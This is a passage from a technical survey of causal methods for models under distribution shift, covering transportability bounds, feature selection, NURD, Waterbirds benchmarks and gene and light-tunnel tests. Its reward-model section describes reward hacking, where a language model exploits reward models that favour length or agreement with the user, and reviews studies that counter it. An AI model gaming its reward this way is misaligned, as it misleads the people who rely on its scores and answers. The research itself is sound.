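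| Held-out data, reweighted to break the nuisance relation | the model's accuracy when that relation changes | other nuisances, and changes in how cases look |
| Deliberate alteration of the nuisance | the claim that the model ignores it | other nuisances, and changes that the edit does not imitate |
| Sensitivity to an omitted nuisance | a choice that a small, plausible shift would overturn | whether such a shift will occur |

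The graph of the skin-cancer model implies that the two symptoms are independent among patients with the same value of Y. If they are still correlated within these groups, the graph is missing something, perhaps the effect of a clinic that records values that are too high for both symptoms. This check needs enough data. With 100 patients, a test at the 5% level detects a remaining correlation of 0.1 only about one time in six.

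Several graphs can also imply the same independences. With only one feature, the data fit "the feature causes the disease" and "the disease causes the feature" equally well. If the feature's own mechanism shifts, the feature remains a stable predictor under the first graph, provided that nothing hidden affects both it and the disease, but not under the second. In the skin-cancer graph, the independences within the source are the same wherever the modeler puts the marks.

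Comparing source environments tests stability more directly. If a feature set relates to the outcome differently in two source hospitals, it is not stable across hospitals. Kostin and colleagues note that, under the assumptions of invariant causal prediction, at least one of the sets that pass this test is also stable in the target, but the source data do not show which one.

The reweighting check applies to a finished model. Suppose the held-out data are the 1,000 bird pictures from earlier, 90% of which have matching backgrounds, and a classifier is right on 95% of the matching pictures and 60% of the others. Its ordinary held-out accuracy is 91.5%, which looks fine. Accuracy falls to 77.5% when we reweight the pictures so that matching ones carry half the total weight, and to 63.5% when we reverse the original relation so that they carry only 10%.

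If only the relation between bird and background differs in the target, these figures predict the target accuracy for any mix of matched and mismatched backgrounds. They are less certain than the ordinary score because only 100 pictures have mismatched backgrounds, which gives the 60% accuracy on those pictures a standard error of about five percentage points. The check also uses only pictures that resemble the source, so it cannot detect problems with a new camera or an unlabeled watermark.

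Researchers can alter the nuisance variable in an input and check whether the model's prediction changes. For example, they can paste a cow from a pasture onto sand and see whether the model still predicts "cow". If the prediction changes, the model probably depends on the background, although it may have reacted to the unnatural outline left by the edit. If the prediction stays the same for all of 300 edited pictures, the true rate of changes could still be about 1%. The edit may also be incomplete. Replacing a hospital's name in a patient's record does not alter which tests the hospital tends to order, and these may reveal the same information. Passing the test also does not show whether the model should use the variable, as it should if the variable is a stable cause such as age.

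For an omitted nuisance, the modeler can calculate how large an unexpected shift would have to be to reverse the choice. Suppose X₄, which the modeler believed to be stable, shifts by u. The model with the causes and X₄ has an error of 1/2 + u²/4, so it beats the model with only the causes as long as u is below 1.41 in either direction, or about 0.7 of the symptom's standard deviation in the source. The calculation doesn't show whether a larger shift is plausible, but a dermatologist may be able to judge whether clinics could differ that much in how they record the symptom among equally ill patients.

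### Bounds on the target error

A more systematic approach is to calculate the range of results that the source data and the causal assumptions allow. In the invented pneumonia example, 20% of asthmatic patients die on an ordinary ward and 5% in intensive care. A hospital's overall death rate for these patients depends on its admission policy. Even if we don't know the policy, the overall rate lies between 5% and 20% if the ward and intensive care death rates are the same at that hospital.

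*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) applies partial transportability to the average result of an action. It splits this average into causal factors, reuses the source factors that carry over to the target, and bounds only the rest. The average is partially transportable if the resulting interval contains its value in every compatible target and is narrower than the trivial interval from 0 to 1.

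Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, bound the target error of a predictor. They look for the largest error that is possible in any causal model that reproduces the source data and agrees with the selection diagram. One of their examples has ten yes-or-no causes. The outcome is 1 if an odd number of the causes are present, except that a hidden factor reverses the result in 20% of cases. Two further features carry information about the outcome:

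- W copies the hidden factor almost perfectly in the sources, but its mechanism may change.
- Z equals the outcome in 90% of cases and copies W in the rest, and its mechanism does not change.

The causes may also become more or less common. Jalaldoust and colleagues report the errors in the first three columns of the table, and the worst cases follow from their equations.

| Classifier uses | Source 1 | Source 2 | Target | Worst case |
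|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% | 100% |
| Only the causes | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Only Z | 3% | 5% | 4% | 10% |

The first classifier has the lowest error in both sources, but it is always wrong in the worst target, where W always takes the opposite value to the hidden factor. The classifier that uses Z can be wrong only when Z copies W, which happens in 10% of cases. A modeler who trusts the diagram can therefore prefer Z without target data.

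Such bounds are hard to compute because the marked mechanisms could take any form. Jalaldoust and colleagues use a result that reduces the possibilities to a finite list when all variables are discrete. If a feature X and the outcome are both yes-or-no variables, every case belongs to one of four types: the outcome is always 0, always 1, the same as X, or the opposite of X. Combining these types with the two values of X gives eight groups, whose sizes completely describe an environment. The source data restrict the sizes, and each unmarked mechanism requires certain totals to be equal in source and target. A computer can then search for the permitted sizes that give the largest error.

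The worst-case error in the target can be much higher than the error in either source. In another of the paper's examples, a hidden factor affects both X and the outcome. The classifier that predicts the opposite of X has an error of about 11% in one source and 6% in the other. The target shares the outcome's mechanism with the first source and the feature's mechanism with the second. Working through the constraints with the example's probabilities gives a worst-case target error of about 96%.

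This happens because most cases in the first source have X = 1 and an outcome of 0. The outcome in these cases could be the opposite of X or always 0, and we cannot tell which from the data. In the target, 86% of cases have X = 0, and the classifier wrongly predicts 1 for any of them whose outcome is always 0. Low errors in two sources therefore guarantee very little here. Jalaldoust and colleagues point out that a larger source sample would not remove this kind of uncertainty.

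For larger problems, they represent the mechanisms with neural networks, use the same network parameters wherever source and target share a mechanism, and search for the worst case with gradient methods. Another procedure, Causal Robust Optimization, searches for the predictor with the lowest worst-case error instead of evaluating an existing one.

These bounds assume that the graph and the marks are correct and that only the marked mechanisms are unknown. When the graph is only partly known, a modeler can calculate the bound for each plausible graph and use the largest, in line with the suggestion by Subbaswamy and colleagues to compare solutions across candidate graphs. If one plausible graph has a mark on the outcome, the bound may be too wide to be useful. In the pneumonia example, a new strain could put the death rate outside the range from 5% to 20%.

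### What unlabeled target data add

Hospitals can often collect measurements from new patients well before they know the outcomes. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, use such unlabeled data to choose the features for each environment. Their method, EACS, is meant for problems where the records lack some cause of the outcome and another feature partly makes up for it. In their main example,

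$$Y = C_1 + C_2 + \text{noise}, \qquad M = C_1 - C_2 + \text{noise},$$

where C₁ is unrecorded and all four terms, C₁, C₂ and the two noises, are independent with variance 1. For instance, C₁ could be a patient's level of inflammation and M a laboratory value that reflects it.

With unlimited source data of this kind, the error is 2.0 for a model that uses only C₂ and 1.5 for one that also uses M. If the target hospital has a less precise laboratory and the noise in M has variance q, the error with M becomes 1.25 + q/4, so M improves the predictions only when q is below 3. The modeler can estimate q without any outcomes, because the variance of M minus the variance of C₂ equals 1 + q. Dropping M lowers the error when this difference exceeds 4.

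In practice nobody knows the equations, so EACS learns such a rule from many source environments:

1. Fit a separate predictor for each candidate set of features on the pooled source data.
2. Summarize the features in each source environment, for example by their means, standard deviations and correlations.
3. Measure the error of every predictor in every source environment, and learn a rule that uses the summary to choose a predictor or an average of several.
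4. Calculate the same summary for the unlabeled target cases and apply the rule.

The table compares the mean squared errors of EACS, ordinary least squares on all the recorded features, and a more flexible method that lets every coefficient depend on the summary.

| Test | All features | EACS | All coefficients vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation of the example above | 2.29 | 2.11 | 1.81 |
| Bike rentals, each day an environment | 35.08 | 33.78 | 30.37 |
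| Income, each US state an environment | 0.6165 | 0.6140 | 0.6134 |

EACS was better than the fixed model in all three tests, but the gain was about 4% on the bike rental data, and on the income data it was much smaller than the variation between groups of states. Invariant causal prediction did worst on the bike data, with an error of 47.44. It found no acceptable feature set and predicted the average every time.

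The more flexible method had the lowest error in every row, but it can fail badly in an unfamiliar environment. When Zuo and Wang replaced the learned summary of each state with a fixed one, the flexible method's error for Alaska was 24.11, compared with 0.89 for EACS and 0.78 for least squares. Alaska's summary was far outside the range of the training states. EACS is less prone to this problem because it only selects or averages existing predictors.

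The rule can only reflect changes that occurred in the source environments. In a version of the simulation where M was undisturbed in every source environment, EACS had the same error as a model that always uses M. With only five source environments per type of shift and very noisy outcomes, its error was higher than that model's (2.80 against 2.49). Zuo and Wang also prove a guarantee for the rule's average error, but it assumes that source and target environments are random draws from the same population. A modeler who worries about an unprecedented change cannot make that assumption.

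Some changes can't be told apart without outcomes, however many cases are available. Suppose extra variation with variance 8 enters either the unrecorded cause C₁ or the measurement M. If all the variables are normally distributed, the recorded features have the same distribution in both situations, but a different model is better in each. This comparison assumes that the models were fitted on undisturbed source data.

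| Source of the extra variation | Variance of M | Error with C₂ only | Error with C₂ and M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded cause C₁ | 11 | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Measurement M | 11 | 2.0 | 3.5 |

M has become more valuable in the first situation, since it reflects a cause that now varies more, but it is mostly noise in the second. As Zuo and Wang stress, no rule based on the features can make the right choice in both situations, so someone has to know which change is possible.

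The same applies to the two symptoms of skin cancer. If X₃ shifts by 3, its average in the target rises by 3 relative to X₄, and ten unlabeled patients would usually be enough to detect the change. X₄ still agrees with the causes, which suggests that X₃ is the symptom that shifted, but the features would look exactly the same if a new cause had raised the cancer itself by 3 and the clinic had started recording X₄ values 3 units too low. In that case, the model with the causes and X₄ would have an error of 9.5, and X₃ would be the reliable symptom. Unlabeled data can show which symptom is reliable only if the modeler can rule out a change in how the disease arises.

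### What a few labeled target cases add

Known outcomes from the target allow a direct comparison of the candidates. Kostin and colleagues calculate how many labeled cases this takes in linear regression. Let Δ be the difference between the target errors of two candidate models. The number of cases needed to benefit from the better one is of the order

$$n \approx \frac{1}{\Delta},$$

assuming that the source data are plentiful. With substantially fewer cases, no method can reliably avoid an extra error proportional to Δ for every possible pair of source and target. This holds for methods that average the two models as well as for those that choose one.

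In the skin-cancer example, the model with all the features has a target error of 1/3 + t²/9, and the stable model with the causes and X₄ has an error of 1/2. The difference Δ is 0.83 at t = 3 and 0.083 at t = 1.5, so the smaller shift needs about ten times as many labeled cases. The formula leaves out a constant, so it does not give the exact number of cases. A wrong choice at t = 1.5 also adds only a tenth as much error, so the choices that need the most data are the ones where a mistake matters least.

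Simply comparing the average errors of the two models is less efficient. If the noise is normal and we want the difference to equal two standard errors, this takes about nine cases at t = 3 but about 350 at t = 1.5. Kostin and colleagues designed a procedure that needs fewer cases in favorable conditions. It divides the labeled target cases into two halves and proceeds as follows:

1. Fit a new model on the first half, and discard every source-trained candidate whose predictions differ too much from it. If no candidate remains, use the new model.
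2. On the second half, combine the remaining candidates into one predictor that gives more weight to those with smaller errors.
3. Discard any candidate that is too far from the combined predictor, and repeat until no more drop out.

The first step protects against all the candidates being bad, for example because the outcome's own mechanism has changed. In that case, the result is no worse, up to a constant, than that of a model trained only on the target cases.

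The procedure needs a minimum number of target cases, which grows with the number of features, and the better candidate must be close to the best linear predictor for the target. In the skin-cancer model, this predictor uses all the features with a corrected intercept and has an error of 1/3. At t = 1.5, the stable model's error is 0.17 higher, which is twice Δ. The true requirement at the smaller shift may therefore be more than ten times the figure for favorable conditions.

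Kostin and colleagues tested the procedure on measurements from a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a lamp, polarizing filters and sensors whose causal graph is known. They predicted one sensor reading from other variables. They trained the candidates on three environments with 10,000 measurements each, kept the feature sets that passed the invariance test, and used a new intervention with a strong shift as the target. The ordinary source model had the highest error, followed by anchor regression and then invariant causal prediction. Their procedure reached a low error with few labeled cases and did better than simple selection as the number of cases grew.

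In a second test, the models predicted the lamp's brightness from camera images. The researchers used a fixed image network, CLIP, to turn each picture into 512 numbers, then trained 21 linear models on different combinations of three source environments. Ordinary training, invariant risk minimization and group-robust training on all three sources gave very similar models with high target error. As labeled target cases accumulated, the new procedure successfully moved from the best candidate to a model trained on the target. Simple selection sometimes did worse than using the target cases alone.

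A third test, on the activity of ten genes, lacked causal knowledge to narrow the choice of features. No feature set had passed the invariance test, so the researchers gave the procedure all 512 possible sets, and it had to choose among them using only the labeled target cases. Across the tests, the researchers set the procedure's two constants by a rule of thumb that may not satisfy the theorem, so the experiments support the method more than its exact guarantee.

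Labeled cases can also be combined with the bounds from partial transportability. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025) compares a model fitted freely to a small target sample with one restricted to the distributions that the source data and the selection diagram allow. The restriction noticeably reduces error when there are few target cases. This advantage disappears as the sample grows, because the target data eventually provide more precise information than the causal assumptions.

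## Experiments in which the researcher controls the shift

A modeler who has no target data can simulate it with examples whose outcome and nuisance are both known. The modeler trains on a subset in which the two are correlated and tests on a subset in which the correlation is reversed. This measures how well a training method handles a shift of known cause and size.

### Digits, birds and X-rays

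Puli and colleagues ran four experiments of this kind on NURD, which balances the training data and then penalizes dependence on the nuisance. In each experiment, the model predicts one of two outcomes, so random guessing is right half the time. The scores are averages over ten runs with different random seeds.

The simplest experiment uses artificial data with two features that mix the outcome and the nuisance variable. As the outcome increases, the nuisance variable rises in the source environment and falls, at a steeper rate, in the target environment.

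The second uses images of handwritten zeros and ones in red or green. In the source, 90% of the red images have the label 0 and 90% of the green ones have the label 1. In the target, the colors are swapped. The digit matches the label in only 75% of images in both. NURD uses each image's most intense pixel, which reveals the color, as the nuisance.

For the third, Puli and colleagues made their own split of the Waterbirds pictures. The background matches the bird in 90% of the 3,510 training pictures and in 10% of the 400 test pictures. The fourth mixes chest X-rays from two collections, MIMIC and CheXpert. In the 12,446 training images, 90% of the pneumonia cases come from MIMIC and 90% of the healthy ones from CheXpert. In the 400 test images, these shares are reversed. All the X-rays are reduced to 32 by 32 pixels.

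| Data | Ordinary, source | Ordinary, target | NURD, source | NURD, target | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial numbers | 84% | 39% | 71% | 58% | 62% |
| Colored digits | 90% | 10% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Birds | 91% | 66% | 85% | 83% | 90% |
| X-rays | 89% | 37% | 75% | 61% | none |

The reference for the artificial numbers is the best linear predictor that cancels the nuisance. For the digits, it is the highest accuracy possible without using color. For the birds, it is the score of a model trained on pictures in which bird and background were unrelated. Puli and colleagues could not produce a reference for the X-rays, because that would require knowing every factor that links pneumonia to how an image looks. Some of these factors vary within a hospital, such as the scanners different departments use, and neither collection records them.

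On the digits, ordinary training scored exactly what a rule based on color alone would score, and a better learning algorithm would not have helped. If the errors in color and digit are independent, the odds in the source are three to one that color is right when the two disagree, so the most accurate source predictor always follows color. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes a general tendency for models to favor a shortcut when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones. The digits are an extreme case of this. In the bird pictures, the animal predicts the label well enough that ordinary training still beat guessing after the reversal.

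The two scores for each model also reveal how it did on matching and mismatching cases, assuming that its accuracy on each kind is the same in source and target. For the birds, write m for the accuracy on pictures whose background matches and u for the accuracy on the others. Ordinary training gives

$$0.9\,m + 0.1\,u = 0.91, \qquad 0.1\,m + 0.9\,u = 0.66,$$

so m is 94% and u is 63%. The same calculation gives the other rows below.

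| Model | Matching cases | Mismatching cases |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, ordinary | 94% | 63% |
| Birds, NURD | 85% | 83% |
| X-rays, ordinary | 96% | 31% |
| X-rays, NURD | 77% | 59% |

NURD removed almost all of the bird classifier's dependence on the background. The X-ray classifier still depended on which collection an image came from. It scored 61% on the mismatching images, a large improvement on 37%, but this is only somewhat better than guessing and too low for use in a hospital.

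NURD is also somewhat less accurate than ordinary training when the relation hardly changes. Based on the figures above, ordinary training would do better on birds if more than about 70% of the target pictures had matching backgrounds. The break-even point is about 60% for the X-rays and 75% for the digits. A complete reversal therefore favors NURD most. Puli and colleagues also tested milder shifts and found that the accuracy of ordinary training fell steadily as the relation moved away from the one in the source.

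### Whether source data predicted the result

Puli and colleagues chose their settings without looking at the target, using only held-out source data balanced in the same way as the training data. For the version of NURD that reweights existing images, the score on this balanced data predicted the target score reasonably well. It was 74% for the digits and 81% for the birds, compared with 75% and 83% in the target. For the X-rays it was 68%, seven points higher than in the target, which fits the remaining dependence on the collection.

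In the version that generates new images, the X-ray classifier scored 90% on held-out generated images but only 41% on the real target, which is worse than a coin toss. A modeler who relied on the first score would have badly overestimated the classifier. Puli and colleagues suggest that the generated images may not have varied enough with the nuisance, or that they may have been too unrealistic for a classifier trained on them to work on real ones. With the birds, the generated images were so poor that classifiers trained on them did no better than chance on real pictures.

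The results also depend on the penalty's weight, λ, which Puli and colleagues set to 1 in the main experiments. With λ at 5, some runs on the birds data produced a model that scored about 50%. After they discarded runs with a high loss on held-out source data, the average was 76%, seven points below the main result. They recommend the largest λ at which training remains stable from run to run. A modeler can check stability with source data alone, but needs several runs to do it.

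### Borders as a substitute for the scanner

The nuisance in the bird and X-ray experiments was a strip around the edge of each image. For the birds, Puli and colleagues used everything outside the central 196 by 196 pixels of an image 224 pixels wide, which is 23% of the image's area. For the X-rays, they used a border four pixels wide, which covers 44% of the area because the images are so small.

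Cropping out the border leaves some of the nuisance in the image, because water surrounds the bird on all sides and a scanner affects the whole image. When Puli and colleagues used ordinary training on cropped images, it scored 65% on the birds and 39% on the X-rays, practically the same as with whole images. But if NURD makes the representation independent of the border, it also removes whatever the border reveals about the center.

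For example, suppose one scanner produces slightly brighter images than another. The border's brightness then identifies the scanner, and a representation that contains the lungs' brightness will be related to the border, so the penalty applies to that representation.

The width of the border made little difference. With a border twice as wide, which covers 44% of the picture and must often include parts of the bird, NURD scored 81% on the reversed bird pictures instead of 83%. In a control experiment with no relation between bird and background, Puli and colleagues gave NURD a constant in place of the nuisance. It scored 88%, and ordinary training scored 89%, so NURD's training procedure lowers accuracy very little when there is nothing to correct. The seven-point gap between NURD and the reference on the reversed pictures more likely comes from having only about 350 training pictures with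 unusual backgrounds and from using estimated weights.

### Group-robust training on the birds

The Waterbirds dataset is older than NURD. Sagawa and colleagues made it to test group-robust training, which they called group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO. It replaces the average error with the error of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_g\; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss}(\theta) \mid g\big],$$

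where θ stands for the network's parameters and g runs over the four combinations of bird and background. In the original training set, the 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the pictures, so they hardly affect the average. Under group-robust training, they dominate for as long as the network does worst on them.

Minimizing the largest group loss can fail when a large network memorizes the training pictures. Once it fits every picture, the loss is close to zero in all four groups, whether the network has learned to recognize birds or has memorized the 56 exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined the method with stronger regularization, which keeps the network from fitting the training pictures so closely. This raised the accuracy of the worst group considerably.

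The method needs a background label for every training picture. Researchers later proposed many alternatives, and Waterbirds became a standard benchmark for comparing them. The usual measure is a model's accuracy on the test group where it does worst.

### Whether the benchmarks measure what they should

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that methods that do well on one such benchmark often do not do well on another. This suggests that the benchmarks do not measure a general ability to resist spurious correlations. In published results, the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in varied contexts, and scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated across methods. The scores varied about equally on both, so the disagreement did not arise because one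 benchmark had become too easy to separate the methods.

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark. Ordinary training must do much worse on some groups than on others. Different methods must get different scores. And benchmarks of similar difficulty must rank the methods similarly. By difficulty, they mean how much the spurious correlation, in particular, harms the worst group. They measure it by

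$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{labels of the worst group} \mid \text{features},\, M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(\text{labels of the worst group} \mid \text{features},\, M_{\text{ordinary}})}.$$

Both models have the same architecture, but the first gives small groups more weight during training. K is large if reweighting makes the worst group's correct labels much more probable. If K is near zero or negative, the errors have some other cause, such as a hard task.

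The table gives some of their results. The second and third columns of figures are standard deviations in percentage points. The last column measures how much faster agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference in K grows, so higher is better.

| Benchmark | K | Spread between groups | Spread between methods | Validity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
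| CelebA (hair color in portraits) | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |
| ImageNetBG (objects and backgrounds) | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |

ImageNetBG fails all three requirements, and MultiNLI fails the third. Waterbirds passes all of them and shares the highest validity score with Citybirds, a copy that Bell and colleagues made with urban and rural backgrounds. Part of that score may come from the similarity between the two, since nearly identical benchmarks are bound to agree. Even so, both bird benchmarks are among the better tests available, and the criticism applies more to conclusions people draw from them about other problems.

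For example, group-robust training had the best worst-group accuracy in the same comparison on MultiNLI (75.6%) and on CivilComments, a collection of online comments (72.5%), but LISA, which trains on blends of pairs of examples, did best on Waterbirds (87.0%). Bell and colleagues advise practitioners to compute K for their own problem and choose a method that does well on a benchmark with a similar value. But computing K requires labels for the nuisance, so this advice can help practitioners choose a method only after they have named the nuisance. Bell and colleagues also found that errors in those labels make K less reliable.

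A second objection concerns models that were never trained on the benchmark. Waterbirds tests whether a model picks up a relation planted in its training set, but multimodal language models, which answer questions about images, have already learned relations from their own training data. *SpurLens* (2025) points out that such a model may err on Waterbirds because birds pasted onto new backgrounds look odd. When asked whether a picture contained a waterbird, all the models it examined were less accurate on some backgrounds than on others. *SpurLens* interprets this as a sign of spurious correlations, though the result alone doesn't rule out the odd look of the images as the cause.

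### Reward models

Language models provide a case in which the nuisance is a property of text. After its initial training, a language model usually learns from people's preferences. People compare two answers to the same question, and a separate reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. In the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer 1 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}},$$

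where r₁ and r₂ are the scores. A lead of one point corresponds to a probability of 73%. The language model then trains to produce answers with high scores.

Suppose that longer answers were more often preferred in the comparisons used to train a reward model. The reward model may then give higher scores for length itself, and a language model trained on those scores will learn to write longer answers. Soon the reward model has to score answers much longer than those it learned from, and among these longer answers, length may have little to do with quality. Training on the scores therefore causes the shift. Researchers call the result reward hacking, where the scores rise but the answers do not improve.

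Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, name four nuisances in advance: length, agreement with the user, shortcuts based on particular concepts, and demographic groups. They adapt the theory of counterfactual invariance, which asks for the same prediction whatever the value of the nuisance. Their causal graph has an arrow from the nuisance to people's judgments, and from it they derive the condition that the reward should be independent of the nuisance outright. To enforce this for length, they sort the answers into M bins and add a penalty to the usual training loss:

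$$\lambda \sum_{m,\,m'} \mathrm{MMD}\big(P_m(r),\, P_{m'}(r)\big),$$

where P_m(r) is the distribution of rewards in bin m and MMD is the maximum mean discrepancy, the measure that Makar and colleagues used for X-rays.

Wang and colleagues introduced an artificial correlation between agreement with the user and the preferred response. In each question, the user suggests an answer but expresses doubt about it. The researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the start of the preferred response with 80% probability and the rejected one with 20% probability. A reward model that chose based only on this phrase would select the preferred response 80% of the time. Because there were only 1,727 such examples, the researchers mixed them with a larger set of ordinary conversations when they prepared the underlying language model, Llama-3 8B.

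The outright condition has the same drawback here as it had for birds, because a perfect reward model would give higher rewards, on average, to responses with the phrase. Wang and colleagues also tested a version that avoids this drawback by applying the penalty separately to preferred and rejected responses. They report that their approach reduced all four kinds of bias. But the user in these questions always suggests the correct answer, so agreeing is not a mistake. The experiment therefore tests whether a reward model depends on a stock phrase, which is easier to establish than whether it rewards flattery over truth.

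*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the representation into a causal and a non-causal part and tests the resulting reward model on mathematical problems. When preferred answers were grouped by length, the average reward varied little between groups, with a standard deviation of 0.03. This is good evidence that the reward does not depend on length within that collection. However, the answers came from the same kind of data as the training set, so the test did not reproduce the shift that occurs when a language model is trained to maximize the reward.

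Wang and colleagues use a penalty partly because they consider it very hard to shorten an answer from, say, 100 words to 50 without changing anything else. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) attempts something similar by having a language model rewrite an answer to change its style but not its quality. The reward model is trained to treat the two versions as a tie. Researchers don't have to list every nuisance variable, because one rewrite can change many at once. All the variants trained with these neutral pairs did better than one trained only on changes in quality.

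A rewrite may change an answer's quality because, as the same paper notes, changing a spurious attribute can alter a relevant one, and vice versa. For example, shortening a proof may remove a necessary step, and adding a missing step makes the proof longer. Labeling the two versions a tie would then teach the reward model to ignore a real difference. The paper therefore favors a type of neutral pair that does not require rewriting answers.

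*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) sorts these remedies into those that weaken the influence of spurious attributes and those that strengthen the influence of relevant ones. Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024) extend the second approach in *CARMO*. For each question, a language model writes a list of criteria, such as logical consistency or depth, and then scores the answers by them. If a student asks for an analysis of Napoleon's influence on Europe, for example, the criteria should favor an actual analysis over bullet points that only look thorough.

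Gupta and colleagues prove that for any fixed, finite list of criteria, there is some notion of quality that no weighted sum of them can track. This is a weak reason to abandon fixed lists, because the proof constructs that notion for the purpose, and it need not be one that anybody cares about. Generating new criteria for each question also still requires judgment about what is relevant. The language model now makes that selection, and it may have learned its own bias toward bullet points.

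### Deleting genes

In the experiments so far, researchers changed how often a nuisance accompanied an outcome. In other systems, they can test a causal claim directly by changing a cause and observing what happens.

Peters and colleagues tested invariant causal prediction (ICP) on measurements of gene activity in yeast. Some strains were unaltered, and each of the others lacked a single gene. The researchers treated these two groups as separate environments and used ICP to search for genes that influence the activity of other genes. They then checked the proposed links against deletions they had kept out of the fitting. If ICP identifies gene A as a cause of gene B's activity, a strain without A should show unusual activity in B.

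This is a more demanding test than comparison with an expert's graph, because the deletion shows what actually happens. But it doesn't show that A is a direct cause of B, which is what ICP is meant to find, because A may affect B only through a third gene. The test also examines only the links that ICP reports, so it would have counted ICP's result in the skin-cancer model as a success even though ICP missed one of the two causes.

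### The light tunnel

Physical devices with a known causal graph avoid the hidden common causes in gene data. The Causal Chambers project built such devices for testing algorithms, including the light tunnel that Kostin and colleagues used. A computer can set the lamp's colors, the filters' angles and other controls, so researchers can intervene on one variable at a time and know from physics which others should respond.

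In *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, Goddard and Xiang (2026) consider a case that ICP excludes by assumption, in which the mechanism of the outcome changes. For example, if a new strain makes a disease more common among older patients, there may be no set of features that gives the same probability of disease in the source and target environments.

Goddard and Xiang require less than full invariance. They look for a set S of features for which

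$$P(Y^e = y \mid X^e_S = x) = \rho_y\big(x,\, \psi^e(x)\big).$$

The function ρ is the same in every environment, so the modeler can learn it from the sources. The function ψ may change, but it does not involve the outcome, so the modeler can estimate it from unlabeled target cases.

An effect of the outcome with a stable mechanism makes this possible. Suppose a disease raises a blood marker in the same way everywhere. For patients with features x, such as their age, let g₁(x) be the marker's average among the sick, g₀(x) its average among the healthy, and m(x) its average among all patients in the target. Since m is a mixture of the other two,

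$$P(\text{sick} \mid x) = \frac{m(x) - g_0(x)}{g_1(x) - g_0(x)}.$$

Suppose the marker averages 8 in sick patients of a certain age and 2 in healthy ones. If target patients of that age average 5, half of them are sick, and if they average 3.2, 20% are. We can calculate this without any diagnoses from the target. With three possible outcomes, two stable effects are generally enough, because the probabilities must also add up to one.

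In the previous section, a shift in a symptom could mean either more disease or a change in recording. The method resolves this ambiguity by assuming that the marker's mechanism has not changed, so it attributes the whole difference to the disease. If the target laboratory's readings were one unit too high, an average of 5 would become 6, and the estimated share of sick patients would rise from 50% to 67%. Goddard and Xiang prove a bound on the target error that includes a term for this kind of change, but a modeler can estimate that term only with labeled target cases.

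The first tests of the method used simulations in which the causes affected the outcome differently in the target. With two classes and one stable effect, the method classified about 95% of cases correctly. An ordinary neural network reached about 45%. Stabilized regression, a relative of ICP, reached about 50%, because it seldom found an acceptable feature set and guessed when it found none. The simulations satisfy the new method's assumptions and violate those of stabilized regression, so they show how much the assumption about the marker helps when it is true.

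In the light tunnel, the outcome was the brightness of the lamp's green component, which Goddard and Xiang divided into three levels. The brightness stayed in a low range in one environment, a medium range in another, and a high range in the third. They trained on two environments and tested on the remaining one, repeating each of the three combinations 1,000 times with random subsets of 750 measurements per environment. The neural-network version of the method had the highest accuracy in all three combinations. An ordinary network and logistic regression averaged at most about 50% when tested on the low or high range, and about 25% when tested on the medium range, which is worse than random guessing among three levels.

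The new method searched for suitable features and effects without requiring the tunnel's causal graph. Goddard and Xiang report that the combinations it ranked highest often agreed with the known causal relations. This is useful evidence because researchers can't make this comparison in most applications.

The comparison was somewhat uneven, however, because the new method used unlabeled measurements from the target environment and the methods it beat did not. The experimenters set the lamp directly, so the shift was largely a change in how often each lamp level occurred. Established methods for such shifts estimate the new frequencies from unlabeled cases, and comparing the new method with them would be a better test of the value of the causal approach. The lamp's effects on the sensors also stayed fixed in the tunnel. A harder test would change a sensor at the same time as the lamp and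 check whether the method still found a reliable effect.

### A planted nuisance is a known nuisance

These experiments give good reason to expect that methods such as NURD will beat ordinary training when researchers have identified the nuisance correctly and its relation to the outcome changes a lot. They provide no evidence that people can identify it correctly, because the experimenters already knew what it was. Puli and colleagues had colored the digits themselves, and Wang and colleagues had inserted the phrase they penalized.

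Suppose a modeler were given the colored digits without this information and guessed that the nuisance was the slant of the handwriting. If slant is unrelated to label or color, the balancing weights are all about 1 and the penalty has nothing to remove. NURD would then rely on color, as ordinary training does, and score about 10% in the target. The balanced score on source data would be about 90%, so the modeler would see no sign of the mistake.

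## Comparisons on populations that differ naturally

Researchers compare groups that differ naturally, such as regions, schools or types of insurance, to learn how often real populations differ in ways that harm an ordinary model. Experiments with planted nuisances cannot show this. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, used 16 tasks with natural differences to test a common reading of causal theory, that a model restricted to the causes of an outcome should carry over better than a model that uses every feature. The restricted model did not carry over better in any of the tasks.

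### Sixteen tasks

All 16 tasks use tables of records and have two possible outcomes. Fourteen come from TableShift, a collection that Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt presented in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. The table describes six of the 16. Its last column shows how many percentage points of accuracy a model loses in the target if it always predicts the more common outcome. This loss comes only from the change in how often that outcome occurs.

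| Outcome | Source | Target | Features (causal) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | white respondents | other racial groups | 25 (4) | 4.7 |
| Low household income | US citizens | non-citizens | 54 (15) | 21.6 |
| Death in hospital | other insurance | Medicare | 7,491 (5) | 3.9 |
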